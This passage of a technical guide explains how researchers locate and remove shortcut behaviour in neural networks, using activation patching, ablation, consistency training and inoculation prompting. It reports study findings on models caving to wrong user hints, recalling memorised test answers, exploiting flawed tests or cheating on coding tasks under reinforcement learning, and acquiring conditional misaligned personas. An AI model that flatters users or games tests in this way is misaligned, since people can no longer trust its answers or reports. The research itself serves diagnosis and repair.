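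*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers explain most of the model's correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. Each rule adds a little support for certain answers, and the correct answer usually gets the most in total.

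Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums to which the rule applied, and by less on others. Slightly more rules applied to the sums that the model got wrong, so the errors didn't come from a lack of applicable rules. Those rules gave the correct answer less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the types of rule themselves, and that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

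The view is hard to test if any simple operation counts as a rule, because simple operations can combine into a general procedure, as a computer's logic gates do when they carry out long division. It is more useful to test whether the combination still works on cases unlike those in training, as the Sokoban agent's combination did on the larger board.

An agent could also switch between rules, with a cue determining which one runs. For example, an agent that learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red may steer by the position of red ground and use other rules in other situations. Such an agent could be very capable without having one procedure that covers every case, and some of its rules could involve planning.

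Research on a chess network found evidence of planning, but also that planning may not decide the move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network of the chess program Leela considers future moves in some positions, even without the program's usual search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this ability varies greatly with the position.

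Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then looked at puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied the network's final output stage to each earlier layer to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the network finally chose a different, usually quieter one. Probes could still read the third move of the right continuation with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Interventions showed that information about future moves still affected the network's preferences.

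The later layers seemed to favour safe play. When the researchers weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, the same change let the network solve 519 more puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference is often useful. A wrong goal doesn't explain why the network discarded solutions it had found, because the search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move.

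These accounts predict different kinds of inconsistency:

| Account | Pattern of behaviour | What the procedure probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Many local rules | Accuracy varies with small changes to relevant details, even without the cue | Partial results that depend on the case |
| A switch between rules | Behaviour changes sharply with the cue and is steady on either side | A result only when the matching rule runs |
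| A general procedure that the agent skips | Good performance across varied tasks until the cue appears | A result without the cue and none with it |
| A general procedure that something overrides | Errors where a learned preference conflicts with the right action | The right result, followed by a different action |

A switch and a skipped procedure can look the same in a test with one cue. Varying the task while the cue is absent helps to tell them apart, because a general procedure, unlike a narrow rule, should cope with unfamiliar cases.

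One network may also fit more than one account. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that simple rules explained its models' comparisons well, but notes that the models may also calculate exactly. The evidence for each side comes from different settings. The arithmetic models had to answer at once, while the Sokoban agent could refine a plan over many ticks. An investigator therefore has to establish what a particular agent does on a particular task, and can't assume from either literature that the agent has a general procedure that a shortcut could bypass.

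## Ablation and patching: showing that the shortcut causes the behaviour

To find out whether the cue or the general procedure produced an answer, the investigator has to change the activations while the network runs and see whether the answer changes.

A typical test has six steps:

1. Collect flips, meaning matched pairs where the agent is right without the cue and gives the cued wrong answer with it. Set some of them aside.
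2. Run the uncued version of each pair and store the activations.
3. Run the cued version, but replace the activations of one component with the stored ones. It is easiest to start with whole layers, then narrow down to attention heads or neurons.
4. Repeat this for every component, and rank the components by how far each one moves the answer back.
5. Replace the top few together on the flips set aside earlier.
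6. Do the same with random sets of equally many components from the same layers.

The usual measure of recovery uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the cued answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the two runs:

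recovery = (D patched − D cued) / (D uncued − D cued)

If D is 4 without the cue, −2 with it and 2.5 after the patch, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Recovery is 0 if the patch did nothing, 1 if it removed the cue's whole effect, and negative if the component had been counteracting the cue's effect.

Replacing a component's activations in a cued run with those from an uncued run tests whether the flip needs that component. The reverse patch tests whether the component is enough to cause a flip. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different results. If either of two heads can carry the cue alone, replacing one in the cued run changes nothing, but inserting one into the uncued run causes a flip. If the flip needs both heads, replacing either one undoes it, but inserting one alone has no effect.

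### What each replacement assumes

- **Zero** assumes that an activation of zero carries no information. But a component's normal output may be far from zero, so later layers may receive an input unlike anything they met in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, treats this as a built-in drawback of the method.
- **The average** over many inputs assumes that a typical value is neutral. It removes everything that varies from one input to another, so it erases information about the question as well as the cue.
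- **Values from the uncued run** assume that the two inputs differ only in the cue. The patch then changes only what the cue changed, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this method. The words of the cue have no counterpart in the uncued prompt, so researchers often patch at the last token, where both prompts line up.

The third method can't show whether the general procedure also depends on the component, because on an uncued prompt it would replace the activations with themselves and accuracy could not fall. To test for that dependence, the investigator has to substitute the average activations or those from a different uncued question.

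### How a patch can mislead

Damage to the network can look like recovery. Suppose D is 3 without the cue and −3 with it, and a patch damages the model so badly that it scores every option equally. D is then 0, and recovery is 3/6, or 0.5, although the model is only guessing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each answer's score separately. It also helps to count how often the right answer returns, because a model guessing among four options is right only about a quarter of the time.

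Random components are a useful control, but a random head may have a much smaller output than the suspected one, so replacing it disturbs the network less. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a stricter control on image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its average, then made a change of the same size in the same place but with its values shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on average. The drop therefore depended mostly on where they made the change, and was little evidence of what the block computed. In another network, DeiT-Small, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. The random changes in the DECOY knockout served a similar purpose.

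Backup components can cause the opposite error by hiding a real effect. Some heads that normally contribute little become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a head that contributed 1 unit would seem to contribute only 0.3. Redundancy can be even greater in groups. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type at once, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately.

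A patch can also create a state that never occurs naturally. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the name normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers corrupted the prompt with random noise, these heads split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When they instead swapped one name for the other, the heads kept their normal pattern with the names' roles reversed, so a realistic alternative prompt is safer than noise.

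An unnatural state may even produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction within the activations, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that controlled whether the model wrote "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly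 on the planted pathway.

Liu and Chen took unmodified models and replaced all the activations at one layer and position with those from a real run. They found no successes that relied on neurons outside their normal range. But their check caught at most 2.6% of the cases where a planted pathway used only normal values in an unusual combination. Simple patches from a matched run are therefore safer, though a clean result doesn't prove that the model took its usual route.

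### Removing each route in turn

The strongest design removes the cue route and the general route separately. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for an agent that answers four-option questions. A true cue points to the right option and a false cue to a wrong one.

| Version of the agent | No cue | True cue | False cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 92 | 40 |
| Cue route removed | 90 | 90 | 90 |
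| General route removed | 27 | 88 | 8 |

With the cue route removed, the agent is right 90% of the time whatever the cue. The cue therefore acts through the removed components, and the general procedure works without them. But this doesn't yet show that the cue bypasses the general procedure. The agent might treat the cue as evidence and reason its way to the cued answer. If the removed components bring the cue into that reasoning, removing them would also give 90% accuracy for every cue.

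Removing the general route separates these possibilities. If the cue had to pass through the general procedure, the removal would also end the cue's influence, and accuracy would be about 25% in every column. Instead, the agent still follows the cue, which makes it right 88% of the time when the cue is true and 8% when it is false. Damage alone would not explain the 8%, because a damaged agent that guessed would be right about 25% of the time. The 27% accuracy without a cue is close to chance, which suggests that the removal was thorough.

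Together, the two removals also give an estimate of the gate g from the earlier formula, the probability that the intact agent uses the shortcut. With a false cue, the shortcut alone is right 8% of the time and the general procedure 90%, so

0.40 = 0.08g + 0.90(1 − g)

which gives a g of about 0.61. With a true cue, no value of g works, because the intact agent scores 92% and neither route alone exceeds 90%. Either the two routes reinforce each other or the small difference is chance.

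The separation can fail in several ways:

- Removing the cue route lowers accuracy to, say, 60% in all three columns. The general procedure needs some of the same components, or the removal did general damage.
- Removing the general route leaves about 27% in all three columns. The cue may act through the general procedure, or the investigator may have removed a final stage that both routes use to write the answer.
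- Removing the general route leaves 70% without a cue. The investigator has missed part of the route, or a backup has taken over.

Even a clean separation doesn't show whether the intact agent skipped the general procedure or overrode its result. The investigator can check by applying the procedure probe to the intact agent's runs in which the cue was false.

### Heads that carry a hint to the answer

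In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the cue route in models that answer multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning first. They used four kinds of hint towards a wrong option: a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example showing the same question with a wrong answer. They say a model caves when it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted option with it.

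They patched each head in a band of middle layers with its output from the uncued run, at the last token of the prompt. They then patched the eight most effective heads together. When tested on flips that were mostly not used to select the heads, this restored the right answer in 92% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 85% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% for Gemma-2-9B. Patching random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8% of cases. In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight restored it in only 44% of cases, so the effect was spread over more heads.

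To test whether different kinds of hint rely on the same heads, the researchers selected heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth. Intervening on these heads undid 81% to 98% of the flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. This suggests that the hints share at least part of a mechanism, since heads selected this way should otherwise have had little effect on the fourth kind.

The researchers divide the heads into readers, whose strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the hinted option, and writers, which usually attend elsewhere but undo many flips when patched. The evidence for the writers is much better, because most readers had almost no effect when patched alone, and a head may attend to a letter simply because the model is about to choose it. Even without a hint, readers attended most to a given letter on 22% to 47% of the questions that the model answered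 with that letter, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly.

Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in the small Gemma-2-2b model. Patching three readers undid 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when they held the writers at their cued values. Patching three random heads from the same layers undid 10 flips, and 3 with the writers held. The writers therefore pass on signals from many heads, and the test does not single out the readers as the source. The circuit also mattered much less on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Patching it on open questions undid 16% of Gemma-2-2b's flips and 7% of Llama's, and the Llama result was barely better than random.

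A cue route may be hard to remove cleanly. In one of their tests, replacing the output of the best single head in OLMo-2-7B with its average lowered caving from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy without a hint from 100% to 83%. In the other four models tested this way, replacing the best head's output reduced caving hardly more than replacing a random head's. No single head was necessary, as we would expect if several heads carry the same signal.

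These models may not work out the answer when a cue is present, or they may work it out and then follow the cue instead. The patch restored the right answer while leaving most of the cued run unchanged, so the rest of the network may still have held that answer. But the inserted activations came from a run in which the model answered correctly, so they may have supplied the right answer themselves. This is a real possibility, since Gupta and colleagues note that the heads they study may overlap with heads that select answer letters. Inserting activations from a different uncued question, with a different right letter, would help show whether this happened.

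Some evidence suggests that the response to hints is not sensible deference. Gemma-2-2b chose the hinted option on 71% of 80 questions even when the user admitted knowing nothing about the topic and being almost certainly wrong, compared with 14% without a hint. Reasoning before answering also helped most where the model could work out the answer. In Tulu-3-8B, a model built on Llama, reasoning first cut caving from 84% to 10% on arithmetic but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

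### What each stage of training changes

Gupta and colleagues found that base models, which are pretrained but not yet trained as assistants, already follow hints when they are given the question as plain text, although researchers often blame this kind of deference on assistant training. On questions that both versions could answer, the Llama base model switched to the hinted answer 75% of the time and its assistant version 58%. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 71% and 25%. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate rose from 33% to 43%, but the rise was not significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the models' written answers.

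The heads also seem to exist in the base model. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question led the Llama base model to follow hints in chat format without further training. Patching six heads found in the assistant version undid 53% of the resulting flips. Patching the writer heads alone undid 48%, the reader heads alone 2%, and random heads at most 7%.

In another test, they copied the base model's weights for these heads into an assistant model based on Llama, and its caving barely changed. This suggests that later training did not build the behaviour into these heads. It is weaker evidence that the whole mechanism existed before that training, because the copied heads still received their input from the retrained parts of the network.

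The later stages had different effects:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** made the response appear in chat format. About 200 general assistant examples without hints were enough. The tuned Llama models then chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on 939,000 examples. The researchers had chosen questions on which another assistant model caved, so these rates are higher than usual. The training also taught the base model to answer in this format at all, which it had rarely done correctly before.
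- **Direct preference optimisation**, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has less evidence behind it. In the one model where the researchers report its separate effect, Zephyr, hints raised the probability of the hinted option by a further 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.
- **Reinforcement learning**, the final stage, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. The exception was a model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights had barely changed during this stage.

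The general examples contained no hints, so they can't have taught the model that hints predict the right answer. The model learned the habit in an earlier stage, so an investigator who searches only the last training set for a correlation may find none.

To see how reinforcement learning strengthened the response, Gupta and colleagues took model copies from before and after that stage and ran each with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, this moved each copy 61% to 73% of the way to the other's response. Their first control test failed in Tulu because some random sets of layers had nearly the same effect. Those sets included the layer with the main writer. In a second round, they used 40 random sets that excluded all the suspected layers, and each moved the response by less than 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the change works through the suspected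 layers. However, it rests on fewer than 60 questions per model, and the researchers separated out the writer's layer only after seeing the first results.

### When the cue is a familiar problem

A whole problem can also act as a cue if the model saw it during pretraining and remembers the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards couldn't teach it which solutions were right, because they were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers.

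*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training instead activates memorised answers. The researchers gave models part of a question and tested whether the models could complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often do this on the MATH-500 problem set, which suggests that it had seen those problems before. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B could not. For comparison, the researchers used LiveMathBench, a problem set without known leaks.

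They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As training with wrong rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity on the right answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen's pattern is consistent with recalling the answers, but its perplexity on them would also fall if it got better at calculating, and the training could have separately harmed its general language ability.

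### The proposed trigger and adapters

Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, to find where the change happened. Patching the MLPs, the blocks that process each token position separately, restored more accuracy than patching attention heads. Accuracy recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Disrupting the MLP weights had its most distinctive effect around layers 21 and 22. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the memorised answer and that the later layers adapt the network's internal state to it. The patching result alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, since recovery was also high in earlier layers.

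A more direct test was to reset the MLP weights in each group of layers to their values in the base model. The researchers used questions that Qwen had got wrong before the training and right afterwards, which they treat as leaked. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
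| Only layers 21–22 keep their training | 80 | 32 |
| Base model | 78 | 50 |

Resetting the proposed trigger removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy on questions that the model had always solved hardly changed. On MinervaMath, keeping the trained layers 18 to 22 and resetting the rest gave 46%, below the base model's 50%. These layers therefore can't produce the gain alone.

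The researchers chose these questions because the base model had got them wrong, but the last row of the table shows that it solved 78% of the MATH-500 ones in this test. It could evidently solve many of them on another attempt, so a change from wrong to right is weak evidence that a model has recalled a leaked answer.

The researchers also scaled the activity of ten neurons per layer up or down. On the leaked questions, suppressing those in layer 18 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. But the researchers chose the neurons partly because their output favoured the right answer, so amplifying them could raise accuracy whether the model recalled the answer or calculated it. Across all 28 layers, changes in accuracy of 5 points or more were also common outside the proposed circuit.

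In a further test, a probe in layer 19 controlled when neurons were suppressed. It flagged 79 of 128 supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions, and the suppression made the model fail 19 that it had previously solved. Accuracy on three newer problem sets did not change, but the probe flagged none of their questions, so no neurons were suppressed and the result doesn't show that suppression would be harmless on new problems. A better control would suppress the same neurons on new problems regardless of the probe, and an equal number of randomly chosen neurons on the flagged questions.

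The comparisons with other models give only partial support. Llama and OLMo showed no similar recovery from patching, but they had gained little accuracy, so there was little to recover. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it did improve and seemed to have seen the test problems. The effect of disrupting its MLP weights peaked similarly, at layer 33, but it did not show the middle-layer recovery found in Qwen2.5-Math. Yan and colleagues suggest that its memories were less strongly activated. On LiveMathBench, the resets had a larger effect on questions that Qwen2.5-Math had always solved than on newly solved ones, so the layers may also contribute to ordinary problem-solving.

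### Did Qwen bypass its reasoning?

One of Yan and colleagues' examples asks for a + b, where the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 has the form a < x < b. In one attempt, the model correctly worked out −1 < x < 5 and answered 4. In the failed attempt, it did not add 1 to the upper bound, got −1 and 4, and answered 3. Each answer follows from the written steps. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to a weak signal in layer 19, but an ordinary slip explains it just as well.

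Another example looks much more like recall. The problem is to find the value of an infinite sum, which is 2. With the selected neurons amplified, the model listed partial sums that rose past 2.5, then wrote that they were approaching 2. The answer is correct, but the model can't have got it from those partial sums.

The evidence makes it likely that memorised material contributes to Qwen's gains on familiar tests and that the middle layers are involved. It doesn't establish that the model generally bypasses its reasoning, because a model may memorise methods as well as answers, and familiar problems may also be easier to solve by reasoning.

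A crossed test would separate these possibilities better. The investigator could change a number in each familiar problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on recall should then give the old answer, and one that calculates should give the new one. If layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall, resetting them should make the model give the old answers less often without making it worse at finding the new ones.

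## Removing a shortcut and checking the repair

A developer who finds a shortcut must first decide whether to remove it. A cue that is usually right can save computation, and a user's hint may contain information the agent lacks. Ideally, the agent would use the cue only when it is informative.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, give a rule for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the agent's own answer is right with probability p, and an independent source that is right with probability r gives the other answer. The odds in favour of the agent's answer are then

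p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

The agent should switch when these odds fall below 1, which happens when r is greater than p. For example, if a source is right 80% of the time, the agent should switch to the source's answer when it is 70% sure of its own, but not when it is 90% sure.

Most repairs have the simpler aim of weakening the cue. Varied training experience, the tool-necessity reward and the scrubbing of robots' visual features all work this way.

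### Four kinds of consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without a cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta and colleagues compared four versions:

- **Output text (BCT):** The model answers a question without the cue, then learns to give that answer when the cue is present.
- **Internal activations (ACT):** Training pulls the activations on the cued prompt towards those of the original model on the uncued one.
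- **Attention patterns (AttCT):** Training makes each attention head attend to the question in the same way with and without the cue.
- **Answer rates (RMCT):** Reinforcement learning encourages the model to choose the cued letter as often with the cue as without it.

The reward for matching answer rates is

reward = −(cued rate − uncued rate) × (y − cued rate)

where y is 1 if an answer gives the cued letter and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model chooses B 60% of the time when a hint suggests B and 20% of the time without the hint. Each answer of B then earns −0.16 and each other answer earns +0.24, whether or not B is correct.

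Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggested answer. The models had to answer immediately with a letter. The test used 465 other questions, with the trained cue and five new kinds of cue, such as an argument for a wrong option. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, though they made some after seeing the results of earlier experiments. Of 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the predictions.

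The first two columns of figures below show how often a wrong cue changed a correct answer to the cued one. The last two show the share of this effect that training removed in a separate test that varied the cue's position. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Trained cue | New cues | Removed, cue first | Removed, cue last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0 | 54.6 | – | – |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 95.1 | 18.0 |
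| Gemma, ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 91.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 92.4 | 38.2 |
| Llama, original | 55.5 | 42.1 | – | – |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4 | 34.8 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2 | 18.8 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

All four methods weakened the trained cue, and accuracy without a cue fell by at most 5 points. They had less effect on new cues. For BCT on Llama, the average did not change because arguments for a wrong option swayed the model more often (74% of the time, up from 51%), while most other cues lost influence.

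### Why true cues lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues also took questions that the models answered wrongly without a hint, and added a hint pointing to either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before BCT, Gemma followed 62% of the correct hints and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it followed 6% of the correct hints and 5% of the wrong ones. Across both models and all four methods, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

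The training objective explains much of this. Suppose the correct answer is B, but the model answers A without a hint. BCT then trains it to answer A whether the hint suggests B or C. The other methods also treat any influence of the hint as an error. In the training data, 80% of the hints were wrong. Even when the hint was right, Gemma's target answer differed from it on 144 of 239 questions.

A model could also learn little from these hints about when to trust them. They were right about 20% of the time, which is close to chance, and nothing in their wording showed which ones were right. To use them selectively, a model would have to rely on its own uncertainty, following a hint when unsure and resisting it when confident.

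One variant, Bayes-BCT, was meant to teach this by shifting each target towards the hinted answer, as if the hint were right with probability r. With four options and r = 0.8, a hinted option the model gave a 25% chance rises to 80%, while one it gave 5% rises only to 39%. Another variant, gold-gated BCT, used the answer key to keep correct targets, correct wrong ones when the hint was right and drop the remaining questions.

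Neither Bayes-BCT nor gold-gated BCT taught the models to follow correct hints and ignore wrong ones. On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced the following of correct hints by 38 points and of wrong hints by 30. Bayes-BCT reduced them by 28 and 19 points respectively, and gold-gated BCT by 24 and 23. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced the following of wrong hints. Bayes-BCT assumed that hints were far more reliable than they were in the training data, which may be part of the problem. The answer key provided correct training targets but no feature that would distinguish right hints from wrong ones on new questions.

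### Position and the surviving circuit

The repair was usually weaker when the cue came after the answer options. This pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues compared cues that had been about equally effective before the repair, so differences in cue strength don't explain it. In that comparison, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect of cues before the options and 17% of the effect of cues after them.

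This may be because these models process text from left to right. A cue before the options can change how the model processes them, whereas a later cue has to influence the answer more directly. Training with early cues may barely change that direct influence.

Placing the training cues at all four tested positions helped BCT remove the effect of a final cue, by 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama it removed only 38% of the effect of an initial cue, down from 72%, and the repair was still not selective.

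The researchers then tested the attention heads they had traced in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Replacing these heads' activations with their uncued values corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, patching the circuit had corrected 82% of cue-induced errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

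Most of the remaining errors involved new kinds of cue, so they are weak evidence of how training affected the response to the trained cue. Patching corrected 72% to 97% of the errors involving the trained cue, so the circuit still works when the repair fails. However, only five such errors remained to test after RMCT on Llama.

The researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time, to find where the repair acted. For ACT and AttCT, copying either block before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the repair, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the circuit.

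### A preference for D

RMCT on Gemma seemed more effective than it was because the model had begun to answer D on 54% of questions without a cue, which can look like resistance to hints. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that always answers D has identical rates with and without the cue. At higher learning rates, RMCT collapsed to a constant answer.

For a stricter test, Gupta and colleagues counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter. RMCT then removed 18% of the cue's effect when the cue came just after the options, down from 54%, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt, down from 38%. BCT removed 36% and 14% on the same test. On Llama, RMCT still removed 63% and 51%, so its advantage on that model seems real.

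### Can a model learn when to trust a cue?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning with a cue that was right half the time, such as a claim that 90% of people chose a certain answer. They rewarded the model for correct answers, gave it a bonus for resisting a wrong cue, and penalised it for following a wrong cue or for answering wrongly when the cue was right. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with wrong cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%.

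On a separate set of validation questions, accuracy with right cues also rose, from 71.3% to 78.3%, but accuracy without any cue rose more, from 66.2% to 80.8%. The gap between accuracy with right and wrong cues grew only from 8.0 to 9.6 points. The model seems mainly to have got better at the questions, so good accuracy with right cues doesn't show that a model uses them.

Wang and colleagues want the model to ignore the cue, but their reward doesn't quite encourage this when there are two options and the model can't tell which is right. In that case, if the bonus for resisting a wrong cue is more than half the penalty for contradicting a right one, opposing every cue earns more than following every cue.

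Yang and Yeung provide better evidence that selective use is possible. They first used preference training that ignored the source's reliability. As they gave more weight to accepting corrections, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of corrections from a reliable source rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of corrections from a useless source fell from 85% to 0%. This training changed how readily the model accepted corrections in general, without teaching it to distinguish between the two sources.

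They then stated the source's reliability, r, in each prompt and trained the model to switch only when r exceeded p. The model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. Training it instead to imitate the same target answers gave only 50%.

The model's reliability threshold was still about 10 points higher than the rule's. The model handled percentages reasonably well but not statements such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". It also relied on the figure in the source's testimony even when a separate record contradicted it, so a source could gain influence by exaggerating its own reliability.

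### Naming the unwanted behaviour in the prompt

Some useful training examples also contain an unwanted behaviour, and discarding those examples would lose too much data. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes a request for the behaviour, which is dropped afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". After training, the model answered in English when the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals.

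Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. If the model is already likely to speak Spanish when told to, training does less to change how it speaks in general. The wording matters. When the training data contained insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors prevented wider misbehaviour, but a similar one without that detail did not. To inoculate a model against following hints, a developer might tell it during training to give whatever answer the user suggests.

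*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes recontextualization as generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training the model on those answers under a prompt that permits it. The model thus practises behaving well where it could have misbehaved. In tests, the method helped only when the training prompt was more permissive than the one that produced the answers.

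An inoculation instruction can become a new cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts in a certain format. They inoculated the dataset with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, the model then almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered the claim. Results varied greatly between runs, and another inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

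Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when the exact instruction was restored. The rate was 21.6% when the training answers came from another model.

A prompt's wording does not always predict whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against harmful advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% with the training instruction. They compared the model's activations on each of many other prompts with those from the inoculated training examples. Activation similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment,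 compared with 0.67 for text similarity. The result is correlational, but it suggests a way to choose prompts for a retest.

Other studies from 2026 have tried to narrow the trigger:

- Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, paired a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them often. The unwanted behaviour appeared less under unrelated prompts, but users could still request it.
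- Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a learned token that they removed before deployment. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced 0.1% misaligned answers, compared with 32% after the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. But it did little against agreeing with a user's wrong answer, which is the task closest to following a hint. The rate was 27.4%, compared with 29.8% without inoculation.
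- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also used a special token, but prompts with similar cues could still bring back the behaviour.
- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) combines the two approaches. It treats the inoculation instruction as a cue and trains the model to answer as it would without it.

Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a flawed test almost every time when given the training instruction, but hardly ever without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt. Without inoculation, the rate was about 50% under the prompt used in training.

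Consistency training can make an agent ignore useful hints, while inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour intact but dependent on a new trigger.

### A retest protocol

A retest should cover both weaknesses, using tasks that the repair did not train on:

1. **Set up the comparison.** Test the original agent, the repaired agent and a control that received the same training without the cue. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, such a control achieved two thirds of BCT's improvement on Gemma but made Llama follow the trained cue more. Test the exact version that will be deployed. Merging the trained changes into the models' rounded weights altered 48 of 51 versions by more than the researchers' preset tolerance.

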